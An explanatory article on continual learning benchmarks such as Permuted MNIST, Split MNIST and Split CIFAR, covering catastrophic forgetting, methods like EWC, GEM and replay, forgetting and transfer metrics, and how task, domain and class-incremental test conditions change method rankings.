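# Continual learning benchmarks such as Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR, and what they fail to measure

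## What is continual learning, and why does it need its own benchmarks?

Continual learning means training one machine learning model on data that arrives in sequence, with little or no access to earlier data. The sequence usually consists of tasks, such as telling zeros from ones and then twos from threes, and the aim is a model that can do all of them at the end. People do this routinely, but artificial neural networks mostly do not. When a network trains on a new task, its performance on earlier ones tends to collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The problem is old, but *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes learning without forgetting as one of the field's major unresolved challenges.

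Adding new data to a large model is also expensive, because companies tend to retrain the whole model from scratch on both the old and new data (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024).

### How training in sequence overwrites earlier learning

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters, written together as θ. Training lowers a loss L(θ), a number that is large when the network's answers are wrong. The gradient ∇L(θ) holds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and each training step moves the weights a little way downhill:

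θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice engineers shuffle the training set, compute the gradient on a small batch of examples, take a step, and go on to the next batch, often passing over the whole set several times.

Because the examples are shuffled, each batch is a fair sample of everything the network should learn, so each training step, on average, lowers the loss on the whole dataset. This assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) spell out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. A sequence of tasks violates that assumption, because while the network trains on task B, every batch comes from B and no data from task A enters the calculation.

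That alone would not explain why A suffers. Suppose training on A ended at weights θ_A, near a minimum of A's loss. The slope there is close to zero, and nearby the loss is roughly

L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ_A) + ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Moving the weights along a flat direction costs A nothing. Moving them along a steep one costs A in proportion to the square of the distance. Training on B pushes the weights wherever B's loss falls, and some of those directions will be steep for A. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, draw the case of two weights: descent on the second task ends at a point that is good for the second task and bad for the first, although another point exists where both losses are low.

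Forgetting need not come from a lack of capacity, since a network that forgets when trained on two tasks in sequence can usually learn both when their examples are mixed together. In 2017, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured the difference on twenty tasks, each made of 1,000 images of handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle. After one pass over the shuffled data of all twenty, a small network averaged 83% accuracy across the tasks, compared with 53% when it was trained on one task after another. With five passes, the shuffled figure rose to 89%, but the sequential one fell to 43% because longer training on each task made the forgetting worse.

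Early researchers knew that new learning would disturb old learning in neural networks, but they expected the damage to be mild. One guess from 1986 was that the many small weight changes would largely cancel out. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen tested this with arithmetic. They trained a network on the seventeen single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. The word "catastrophic" came from a comparison with people, who forget a list of word pairs only gradually when they learn a conflicting one.

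A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognizing them. Ratcliff tried several fixes, including a network with previously learned memories and one with an added context signal, but none solved the problem.

These were tiny networks, built as models of human memory, but larger networks forget too. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a deep network on ten Atari video games in turn, giving it up to one point for each game it played at human level. Under plain gradient descent, the total stayed below one point out of ten. French argues that the same shared weights cause the forgetting and give these networks their ability to generalise, so a remedy that simply stops the sharing would weaken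 that ability.

### Stability, plasticity and the two parts of a network

Researchers describe the difficulty as a tension between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to learn new things. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on balancing the two, explains that too much stability makes a model rigid, while too much plasticity makes it forget what it knew. Kirkpatrick and colleagues deliberately made a network too rigid by penalising every weight equally for moving away from the value it had after the first task. Accuracy on that task then declined much less, but the network could no longer learn the second one properly.

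A better method may improve both sides of the trade-off, since weights that serve both tasks often exist. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes stability from immutability, because a learner should revise what new evidence has overturned. It also treats loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new tasks after long sequential training, as a separate failure from forgetting, though a network can suffer from both.

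An image classifier can be divided into two parts. All the layers except the last form the feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x), its representation. The last layer, the output head, multiplies that list by a matrix of weights W to give one score per class, W·h(x). The network predicts the class with the highest score.

Experimenters can give each task its own head (a multi-head network) or make all tasks share one (a single-head network). With separate heads, the experimenter has to supply the task's identity with each test image, and the network only has to separate the few classes within that task. A shared head makes all the classes compete with one another. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019) note in *A continual learning survey* that this adds interference during learning as well as more outputs to choose from.

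Accuracy on an old task can fall for two different reasons, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish them. The feature extractor may have changed so much that it no longer separates the old classes, or the features may still be good and the problem may be in the output head. For example, suppose a shared head learns zeros and ones, then trains only on twos and threes. Zero and one are never the right answer in the new data, so every batch pushes their scores down. The model may then classify a zero as a three even if its features still separate zeros from ones well.

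### Methods, and the two results that frame them

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, sort the remedies into five groups, and van de Ven and colleagues sort them into six. Four ideas cover most of the methods that appear in benchmark results.

Regularisation methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, does this with the curvature argument above. It estimates how steep task A's loss is along each weight i by a quantity F_i, the diagonal of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix, and trains on task B with the loss

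L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

where λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, stiffer where A's loss is steeper. Synaptic intelligence, from Zenke and colleagues, uses a similar penalty but computes importance during training, by adding up how much each weight's movement contributed to lowering the loss. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication that reuses the original title, confirmed that EWC forgets much less than plain training on digits with shuffled pixels and on rotated digits, at a slight cost in learning new tasks. The family is weaker where a network has to choose among classes from different tasks; van de Ven and colleagues report that it often fails to learn the boundaries between them.

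Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into current training, using either a small set of saved data or imitations generated by a second model. Relatively few examples can be enough, because keeping a skill generally takes less training than learning it. Replay requires extra storage and computation, and it raises privacy concerns when the data are personal.

Gradient constraints change the direction of the training step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory (GEM) keeps some examples of each old task k and computes the gradient g_k of the loss on them. If the inner product of g_k with the new task's gradient g is negative, a small step on the new task would raise the old task's loss. GEM then replaces g with the nearest vector whose inner product with every g_k is nonnegative.

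Growing architectures add new parts to the network for new tasks. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) introduces a method that freezes the existing network when a task ends and adds a new one beside it, with connections that let the new network reuse the old features. This prevents forgetting because the old weights never change. But the number of weights grows with every task, and at test time someone has to specify which task an input belongs to.

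Researchers judge each of these methods against two reference results. Finetuning trains on each task in turn without trying to prevent forgetting, while joint training uses the data of all tasks together. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) treats them as the lower and upper bounds for any method, and a method's place between them is often more informative than its raw score. On the rotated digits with five passes per task, finetuning reached 43% and joint training 89%. EWC reached 61%, closing about two fifths of that gap, and GEM closed all of it.

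Joint training and finetuning are only loose upper and lower bounds on accuracy. With a single pass per task, GEM scored 86% against joint training's 83%, probably because it went back to its stored examples at every step while the joint run saw each example once. In *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a baseline that froze everything except the output layer after the first task beat finetuning, so a method can do the same without its feature extractor learning anything from later tasks.

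### What users want, and what an ordinary test set misses

Forgetting is easy to prevent if nothing else matters. One can keep all the data and retrain on it whenever something new arrives, or keep a separate network for each task and never change the old ones. Neither method satisfies users, and the reasons show fairly well what a continual learner is for.

Continual learning should keep storage and computation within limits as tasks accumulate, ideally close to what training on the new examples alone would require, according to Wang and colleagues. Earlier learning should also help later learning. For example, a network that already classifies many kinds of object should need fewer examples of the next kind. Training a separate network for each task prevents this because the networks don't share what they learn. Ideally, learning a new task would also improve performance on old ones, though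 van de Ven and colleagues say that this has proved hard to achieve.

Users would also like a model that doesn't need a signal when the task changes. Real data seldom come with task labels, and the change may be gradual, with no clear boundary. Several methods still depend on such boundaries. EWC, for instance, computes its importance estimates in a separate phase at the end of each task, so it needs a signal that the task has ended.

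How much each of these matters depends on the use. A phone that adapts to its owner has little memory to spare, while in a data centre storage may be cheap and computation expensive.

An ordinary test set measures almost none of this. It is a sample from the same distribution as the training data, and researchers typically use it to score the finished model with a single average. Van de Ven and colleagues give a simple example of what that average can hide. A model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has forgotten the first task, while a model that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second has failed to learn the second, yet both average 50%.

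Scoring each task separately helps, but it is not enough if testing happens only at the end. A network may score poorly on the first task because it forgot the task or because it never learned it well, and telling these apart requires also testing it just after training on that task. Measuring whether earlier tasks sped up learning on a later one requires a comparison with a network trained on the later task from scratch. Accuracy also doesn't show how much old data a method stored, how long it computed, or whether it was told which task each test example came from. For example, retraining from scratch on all the data would look like excellent continual learning if final accuracy were the only measure.

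Besides a set of images, a continual learning benchmark has to specify the order of tasks, which old data a method may revisit, what information comes with a test image, and when to test the method during training. Most researchers have taken the easier route of making the task sequence from an ordinary image dataset, either by shuffling the pixels differently for each task or by introducing a few classes at a time.

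## How are Permuted MNIST, Split MNIST and Split CIFAR built and scored?

The benchmarks are built from three image collections that machine learning researchers already used. MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images and 100 test images per class. A few lines of code turn each collection into a sequence of tasks.

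### Permuted MNIST

To build K tasks, draw K random orderings π_1, …, π_K of the numbers 1 to 784, one number for each pixel position. Flatten each image into a list x of 784 brightness values and, for task k, replace it with the list x′, where

x′(i) = x(π_k(i)) for i = 1, …, 784

Every training and test image in task k has its pixels shuffled in the same order. The labels do not change, so a shuffled seven is still labeled a seven, although it looks like static to a person. The tasks normally share one output head with ten scores, and the network receives no input indicating which ordering was used. Some versions leave the first task unshuffled, as in the twenty-task sequence of *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026).

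For a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel, the shuffle makes the digits no harder to learn. Write the shuffle as a matrix P, so that x′ = Px, and suppose the first layer multiplies the image by a weight matrix W. A network with first-layer weights W′ = WPᵀ then computes

W′x′ = WPᵀPx = Wx

which is exactly what the original network computed from the unshuffled image, and no later layer has to change. (A convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels, has no such easy way out.) But W′ is the wrong first layer for the unshuffled images. A network that must handle both tasks cannot swap one set of weights for the other. It has to make room in the same layer for two ways of reading the pixels.

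The test was originally designed to study this kind of remapping. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) asked what happens when a new task has the same underlying structure as an old one but the input arrives in a different format. Their analogy was a Spanish speaker learning Italian. The learner already has the concept of the second person of "to be", and should link the Italian word "sei" to it without damaging the concept or its link to the Spanish "eres". In the digit version, the existing concepts would be pen strokes and the ways they combine into digits, and the network would only have to learn which pixels now make up a stroke.

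Goodfellow and colleagues used two tasks, each with its own pixel ordering. For every combination of two training algorithms and four kinds of hidden unit, they trained 25 networks with randomly chosen settings, first on the old task and then on the new one. The best networks could more or less do both. But the first-layer weights of the best one seemed to detect the same things before and after the second task. They concluded that the higher layers had adapted to the scrambled input, instead of the network remapping pixels to existing concepts. Inspecting one network by eye is weak evidence, but it raised doubts about what the benchmark tests from the start.

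Kirkpatrick and colleagues extended the pair of tasks into a longer sequence, crediting the scheme to Goodfellow's group and a 2013 paper by Srivastava and colleagues. Earlier methods had handled two permutations at most, but EWC learned many more with only a modest rise in errors. Kirkpatrick's group also varied how much of the image they shuffled and measured how far two tasks relied on the same weights. When they shuffled only the middle 8 by 8 pixels, the tasks shared weights throughout the network. When they shuffled 26 by 26 pixels, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output. This last result looks more like the remapping Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped for, although it comes from networks in which EWC was limiting changes to the weights.

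Partial shuffling also lets experimenters control how similar the tasks are. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) define similarity as the fraction of pixels that stay in place, and they shuffle from the centre outwards. At a similarity of 1 every task is plain MNIST, and at 0 every pixel moves.

Rotated MNIST, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used, replaces the shuffle with a fixed rotation between 0 and 180 degrees for each task. Rotation keeps neighbouring pixels together, and a digit turned by 20 degrees looks much like one turned by 30, so what a network learns on one task is useful on the next. At large angles the tasks can conflict, because a six turned upside down looks like a nine.

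### Split MNIST and Split CIFAR

The split benchmarks divide a dataset's classes into tasks and leave the images unchanged. Zenke and colleagues introduced Split MNIST in 2017 with five tasks: zero against one, two against three, and so on up to eight against nine. Each task uses only the images of its two digits, which gives roughly 12,000 training images.

The synaptic intelligence experiments on Split MNIST gave each task its own head with two outputs and computed the loss only over the two digits in the current task, to keep scores for different digits from interfering in the last layer. Guessing therefore gets half the answers right. After all five tasks, a network without protection against forgetting had dropped to that level on the first two tasks, while synaptic intelligence kept them close to their original accuracy. According to *SpaceNet* (2020), most researchers used this form,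 but its own experiments use one head with ten outputs, so the network must choose among all ten digits. The digit pairs also vary, and *Attention-Based Structural-Plasticity* (2019) draws them at random, for example zero with five and one with six.

Split CIFAR-10 usually means five tasks of two classes each, which is the version Graldi and colleagues use. Zenke and colleagues instead split the dataset into two halves of five classes each. Their main CIFAR experiment used all of CIFAR-10 as the first task, followed by five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each.

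Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) introduced the class-incremental form of CIFAR-100 in *iCaRL* because they found no agreed way to test a classifier that keeps gaining new classes. They put the hundred classes in a random order and trained a network on 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 at a time. After each batch of classes, they tested the network on every class it had seen so far, without telling it which batch an image's class belonged to. They repeated the run with ten class orders and averaged the results.

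*Class-incremental learning* describes a common convention among later researchers, which is to shuffle the classes with NumPy's random seed 1993 so that everyone gets the same order. Some experimenters then split the classes into equal tasks. Others train on half of them first and divide the rest into later tasks, on the assumption that a deployed system would start out knowing a good deal. "Base-50, Inc-10" means fifty classes in the first task and ten in each later one.

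The number of classes per task strongly affects how much storing old images seems to help. Rebuffi and colleagues compared their method, iCaRL, which stores up to 2,000 old images, with a method that stores none and instead trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs. With fifty classes per task, iCaRL averaged 68.6% accuracy and the other method 64.5%. With two classes per task, iCaRL averaged 57.0% and the other method 11.7%.

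Papers that use the same number of classes per task can still differ in other details. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* and *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) both put ten CIFAR-100 classes in each task, but one uses a network with a separate head for each task, while the other uses a network that has to choose among all hundred classes.

| Split CIFAR-100 in | Classes per task | Output head | Passes over each task |
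|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2 to 50 | shared | 70 |
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 5 | one per task | 1 |
| *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* | 10 | one per task | 5 |
| *Formalizing Forgetting* | 10 | shared | 1 |

*CARES* (2026), a paper on choosing which examples to store for replay, splits CIFAR-100 in two ways, into twenty tasks of five classes and into five tasks of twenty classes.

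### Why they spread, and who still uses them

These benchmarks quickly became common. *Continuous Learning Benchmarks*, an undated web overview, lists Permuted MNIST in three of the early papers (Kirkpatrick's, Zenke's, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's) and CIFAR splits in three. It also notes that the MNIST and CIFAR variants were not entirely consistent with one another. *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2019) describes MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the most common datasets for testing continual learning algorithms.

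One obvious reason for these benchmarks' popularity is that they run quickly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report that plain training on twenty permutation tasks took 11 seconds on an ordinary processor, while GEM took 77 and EWC 179. Their tasks were small, but the full versions also need little computing power, and the experiments in *Formalizing Forgetting* ran on a single laptop-grade graphics card. A doctoral student can test an idea on dozens of settings in an afternoon.

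Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, add that the benchmarks are reproducible and allow comparison across papers, because anyone can download the images and apply the rule. They also think that much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting came from these benchmarks. Because experimenters control the construction, they can change one thing, such as the fraction of shuffled pixels, and hold the rest fixed.

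Results on the same benchmark are only partly comparable, however. Korte and colleagues point out that a benchmark's name specifies a procedure for making a sequence of tasks, and the actual sequence often differs from run to run. Many experimenters assign classes to tasks at random each time and average over several assignments. Two papers may therefore report Split CIFAR-100 results from different tasks in a different order, and a reader usually can't tell whether a given task grouped similar classes, such as five kinds of tree, or unrelated ones.

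The benchmarks are still in regular use. Graldi and colleagues (2025) used Split CIFAR-10 and Permuted MNIST to study how network size affects forgetting, and Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025), in *ONG*, tested a new training rule on fifteen permuted and fifteen rotated tasks. *Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical Priors* (2026) used Permuted MNIST, Split MNIST and both CIFAR splits as its four standard benchmarks. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) used Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10 to study how representations move during training. Theorists use the benchmarks too, since a small, controlled experiment is often enough to check a prediction. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) tests its theory on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*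 (2026) uses the same four benchmarks as the data-selection paper.

### The accuracy matrix

Most papers before 2017 reported only the average accuracy over all tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed keeping a fuller record. Each time the network finishes a task, the experimenter pauses and tests it on all T tasks, including the ones it hasn't trained on yet. The results fill a table R with T rows and T columns, in which R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training through task i. Here is an invented example with three permuted-digit tasks, where a network that guesses gets 0.10:

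| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| After task 2 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| After task 3 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Each column shows accuracy on one task as the network trains on the tasks in sequence. Accuracy on task 1 starts at 0.98, falls to 0.80 after the network trains on task 2, and ends at 0.62. The diagonal shows accuracy on each task just after training on it, and the entries above the diagonal show accuracy on tasks the network has not yet trained on.

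Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (1/T) Σ_j R(T,j) = (0.62 + 0.85 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.81

Backward transfer measures how much later training changed the accuracy on earlier tasks. It is the mean, over every task except the last, of final accuracy minus accuracy just after learning:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [R(T,j) − R(j,j)] = ((0.62 − 0.98) + (0.85 − 0.97)) / 2 = −0.24

A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later tasks improved the earlier ones.

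Forward transfer measures how well the network does on a task before training on it, compared with the accuracy b_j of a freshly initialised network:

FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j≥2} [R(j−1,j) − b_j] = ((0.12 − 0.10) + (0.11 − 0.10)) / 2 = 0.015

Learning accuracy, which *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (2023) and Graldi and colleagues both report, is the mean of the diagonal. It shows how well the network learned each task at the time:

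LA = (1/T) Σ_j R(j,j) = (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.97

Forward transfer is the least useful of these on the split benchmarks. It measures only how well the network does on a new task before training on it, not whether the network then learns the task faster. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) points out that this kind of transfer is impossible when every task brings new classes. With a shared head, a network trained only on old classes will almost never choose one it has not seen, so R(j−1,j) is close to zero and forward transfer is negative for nearly every method. Some researchers instead measure forward transfer by training a new linear classifier on the network's features.

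### Two learners with the same average

The network in the example, learner A, has an average accuracy of 0.81. A hypothetical learner B would have the same average accuracy if it scored 0.81 on each task right after training on it, stayed at 0.81 from then on, and guessed on tasks it hadn't trained on yet.

| Score | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Learning accuracy | 0.97 | 0.81 |
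| Backward transfer | −0.24 | 0 |
| Forward transfer | 0.015 | 0 |

Learner A learns tasks better than B but forgets some of what it learned, while B forgets nothing. Someone who mainly needs the newest task would choose A, which scores 0.96 on it, but A scores only 0.62 on its worst task, so someone who can't accept a low score on any task would choose B.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest a tie-break: when two models have similar average accuracy, prefer the one with higher backward and forward transfer. On backward transfer that favours B, and it's worth seeing why. Final accuracy on a task is its accuracy just after learning plus whatever changed afterwards. Averaging this over the tasks gives

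ACC = LA + ((T−1)/T) × BWT

and for learner A, 0.97 − (2/3)(0.24) = 0.81. So once two models have the same average accuracy over the same number of tasks, the one with higher backward transfer must have the lower learning accuracy. The tie-break always picks the model that learned its tasks less well in the first place. That may be the right choice for some purposes, but backward transfer adds no independent reason for it.

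The same equation gives learning accuracy from the average accuracy and backward transfer that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report for the twenty rotated-digit tasks. With five passes over each task, finetuning had an average accuracy of 0.43 and a backward transfer of −0.40, so its learning accuracy was about 0.81. EWC had an average accuracy of 0.61 and a backward transfer of −0.11, so its learning accuracy was only about 0.71. EWC forgot much less than finetuning but also learned new rotations less well. GEM did better on both measures, with a learning accuracy of about 0.91 and almost no forgetting.

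The equation also shows how longer training affected finetuning. After one pass per task, backward transfer was −0.08 and learning accuracy was about 0.61. Five passes raised learning accuracy by 20 points, but the network lost more than that when it trained on later tasks.

Rebuffi and colleagues instead measure accuracy over all classes seen so far after each batch of classes, then average those figures over the whole run. This average incremental accuracy counts the middle of training as well as the end. Learner A has an accuracy of 0.98 after the first task, 0.885 after the second and 0.81 after the third, for a mean of 0.89. Learner B's mean is 0.81. This breaks the tie in favour of A, whereas B has the better backward transfer.

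The three scores that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed, and learning accuracy, all leave out the entry R(2,1), the 0.80 that learner A scored on task 1 after task 2. If that entry had been 0.30 and accuracy had then recovered to 0.62, all four scores would be the same. For a sequence of twenty tasks, they use 58 of the 400 entries in R.

### Measuring forgetting

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy with the accuracy just after learning, but a network's best accuracy on a task can come later. With replay, for example, the network may keep improving on an old task as it revisits the stored examples. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore measure the drop from the best earlier accuracy:

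F = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [max_{l<T} R(l,j) − R(T,j)]

For learner A, accuracy on every old task peaked just after training on that task, so forgetting is 0.24, the same as backward transfer with the sign reversed. Chaudhry and colleagues give an example where the two measures differ, in which accuracy on the first of four tasks goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as training proceeds. Backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2, from 0.7 to 0.5, while forgetting gives a loss of 0.3 because it is measured from the peak of 0.8. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a good metric should reflect the improvement from 0.7 to 0.8.

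But under their measure, a network that went 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 would end at the same accuracy and get a better forgetting score, because it never improved. Which definition is preferable depends on whether one wants to measure the network's drop from its best accuracy or its change since it learned the task.

Taking a maximum also inflates forgetting when the tests are noisy. With two classes per task, a CIFAR-100 task has 200 test images, so an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. Over a long sequence, the highest of many such scores will probably exceed the true accuracy by chance, so a network whose true accuracy never changed would seem to have forgotten a little. Backward transfer doesn't have this bias because it always uses the same two entries.

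Chaudhry and colleagues measure intransigence, the inability to learn a new task, alongside forgetting. They train a reference network jointly on all the data so far, then subtract the continual learner's accuracy on the task it has just finished from the reference network's accuracy on that task. If the reference reached 0.98 on every task, learner A's average intransigence would be 0.01 and learner B's 0.17. The score needs extra training runs, but it distinguishes a weak learner from a hard task, which learning accuracy can't do.

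Both measures of forgetting subtract one accuracy from another, and that causes trouble when models start from different levels. Graldi and colleagues illustrate this with two models and two tasks. One reaches 100% on the first task and falls to 80% after the second. The other reaches 40% and falls to 30%. In absolute terms the stronger model forgot more, 20 points against 10. But it lost a fifth of its accuracy, while the weaker model lost a quarter of its own. To compare models like these, Graldi and colleagues divide each task's drop by its peak accuracy:

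CFr = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [max_l R(l,j) − R(T,j)] / max_l R(l,j)

where l runs from task j to the task before last. By this measure, which they call the catastrophic forgetting rate, the stronger model scores 20% and the weaker one 25%, so the ranking reverses. They needed such a measure because they were comparing networks that reached very different accuracies. They note that absolute forgetting had already led to misleading conclusions about whether larger networks forget less.

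Relative forgetting measures the drop in accuracy against zero, even though a network that guesses scores above zero. On Split CIFAR-10 with separate heads, guessing gives 50%. A network that falls from 100% to 50% on a task has lost everything it learned, yet its relative forgetting is only 50%. On a ten-way task, the same fall would leave the network well above chance. Relative forgetting is therefore easiest to interpret when the models being compared face the same tasks with the same head.

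The formulas vary more as other fields adopt these scores, and a forgetting figure is hard to interpret without its formula. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) applies learning accuracy, backward transfer, forgetting and intransigence to models that analyse brain scans. Its version of relative forgetting divides by the accuracy just after learning instead of the peak, and reverses the sign for measures where lower is better. Units also differ between papers. *CARES* gives average accuracy in percent but forgetting as a fraction.

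After training on fifteen permuted tasks with Yadav and colleagues' new rule, a network scored 96% on the last task, compared with 93% for the older method the rule was meant to improve. On the first task it scored 5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Its average accuracy was 33%, compared with 83% for the older method, and its average forgetting was 59 points. These scores show that the new rule learned well and forgot badly, but they don't show what happened inside the network.

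Every score here, from average accuracy to intransigence, is calculated from accuracies, which measure only the share of test images the network labelled correctly.

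## Why can the same benchmark rank the same methods differently?

The accuracies behind these scores depend on what the network has to do at test time, which often differs between papers that use the same benchmark. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias trained networks with EWC on the five digit pairs of Split MNIST in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022). EWC averaged 99% on one version of the test and 21% on another, although the images, the hidden layers and the amount of training were the same.

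### Three test conditions

Suppose a network has trained on all five pairs and the experimenter shows it a 2. In task-incremental learning, the experimenter also tells the network that the image comes from the second pair, so it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, the network isn't told the pair, but it only has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which in the usual pairing means even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network isn't told the pair and has to choose among all ten digits.

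Write x for the image, c for the task it came from and y for its label within that task. The network then has to learn one of three functions:

- task-incremental: (x, c) → y
- domain-incremental: x → y
- class-incremental: x → (c, y)

Learning several musical instruments is task-incremental, because players always know which instrument they are playing. Learning to drive in sun and then in snow is domain-incremental, because the controls stay the same. Learning to tell cats from dogs, and then cows from horses, is class-incremental if the system must afterwards also tell a cat from a cow.

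*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) showed that experimenters can run any sequence of clearly separated tasks as task-incremental, domain-incremental or class-incremental learning. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) draws a similar division. Permuted MNIST is normally domain-incremental. It becomes task-incremental if the experimenter tells the network which pixel ordering is in use, and class-incremental if the network must identify the ordering as well as the digit, so ten tasks make a hundred classes.

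The number of output heads doesn't settle which condition applies. Separate heads are the most common way to use task identity, but a network can also use it in its hidden layers, for instance by switching off a different random set of units for each task. And a single head is compatible with both the domain-incremental and the class-incremental condition, which differ a great deal in difficulty. The 2022 comparison gives these final accuracies on Split MNIST, in percent:

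| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Replay, generated images | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

EWC and replay of stored images score about the same when task identity is supplied, but they are 68 points apart when the network has to name the digit. EWC then does barely better than finetuning. A network scores 20% if it labels only the latest pair of digits correctly. The 2019 experiments had produced almost the same results across the three scenarios, with EWC scoring 98.6%, 64.0% and 20.0%, and generated replay scoring 99.5%, 95.7% and 90.8%.

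The ranking can also reverse. In a 2019 comparison on ten Permuted MNIST tasks, EWC scored 94.7% and generated replay 92.5% when the network was given the pixel ordering. When it wasn't, replay was slightly ahead, 95.1% to 94.3%. When the network had to identify the ordering as well as the digit, replay scored 92.2% and EWC 25.0%.

Changing the dataset also reorders the methods. Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no old images. Instead, it runs each new image through a copy of the old network and trains the new network to give similar answers. On Split MNIST it beat EWC in all three conditions in 2019. On Permuted MNIST it did worse than finetuning in two of them, scoring 69.8% against 81.8% with the ordering known and 72.6% against 78.5% without. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute this to the shuffling, which leaves new images with nothing in common with the old ones they stand in for.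 Generated replay does poorly on realistic colour photographs, which are much harder to generate than digits. On Split CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental condition, it scored 9.7%, against 7.7% for finetuning and 37.6% for replay of stored images.

Rankings also depend on tuning. Several earlier papers had reported that EWC did poorly on Split MNIST even with separate heads, but Van de Ven and Tolias got it to 98.6% by trying penalty strengths (λ) several orders of magnitude above the usual range. Telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients are tiny by the end of each task. EWC computes its importance estimates F_i from those gradients, so they are tiny too, and λ has to be very large to compensate. A researcher who searches only the usual range of λ will therefore rank EWC low with separate heads, the one condition where it does well on this benchmark.

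### Why EWC fails when the network must choose among all classes

With a shared head, the network turns its scores s_k into probabilities p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j). For one training image, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the score of class k is

∂L/∂s_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. For a class that is absent from the new data, y_k is always 0, so the gradient is p_k. That is why every batch of twos and threes lowers the scores for zero and one, and the push fades only when the network gives them almost no probability.

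EWC's penalty protects what the network learned on the first task, which was only how to tell zero from one. Keeping that skill and then learning to tell two from three doesn't teach the network to tell one from two. Van de Ven and colleagues think regularisation methods fail here because they provide no way to compare classes that never appear together in training. Replay allows that comparison by putting old and new classes in the same batch.

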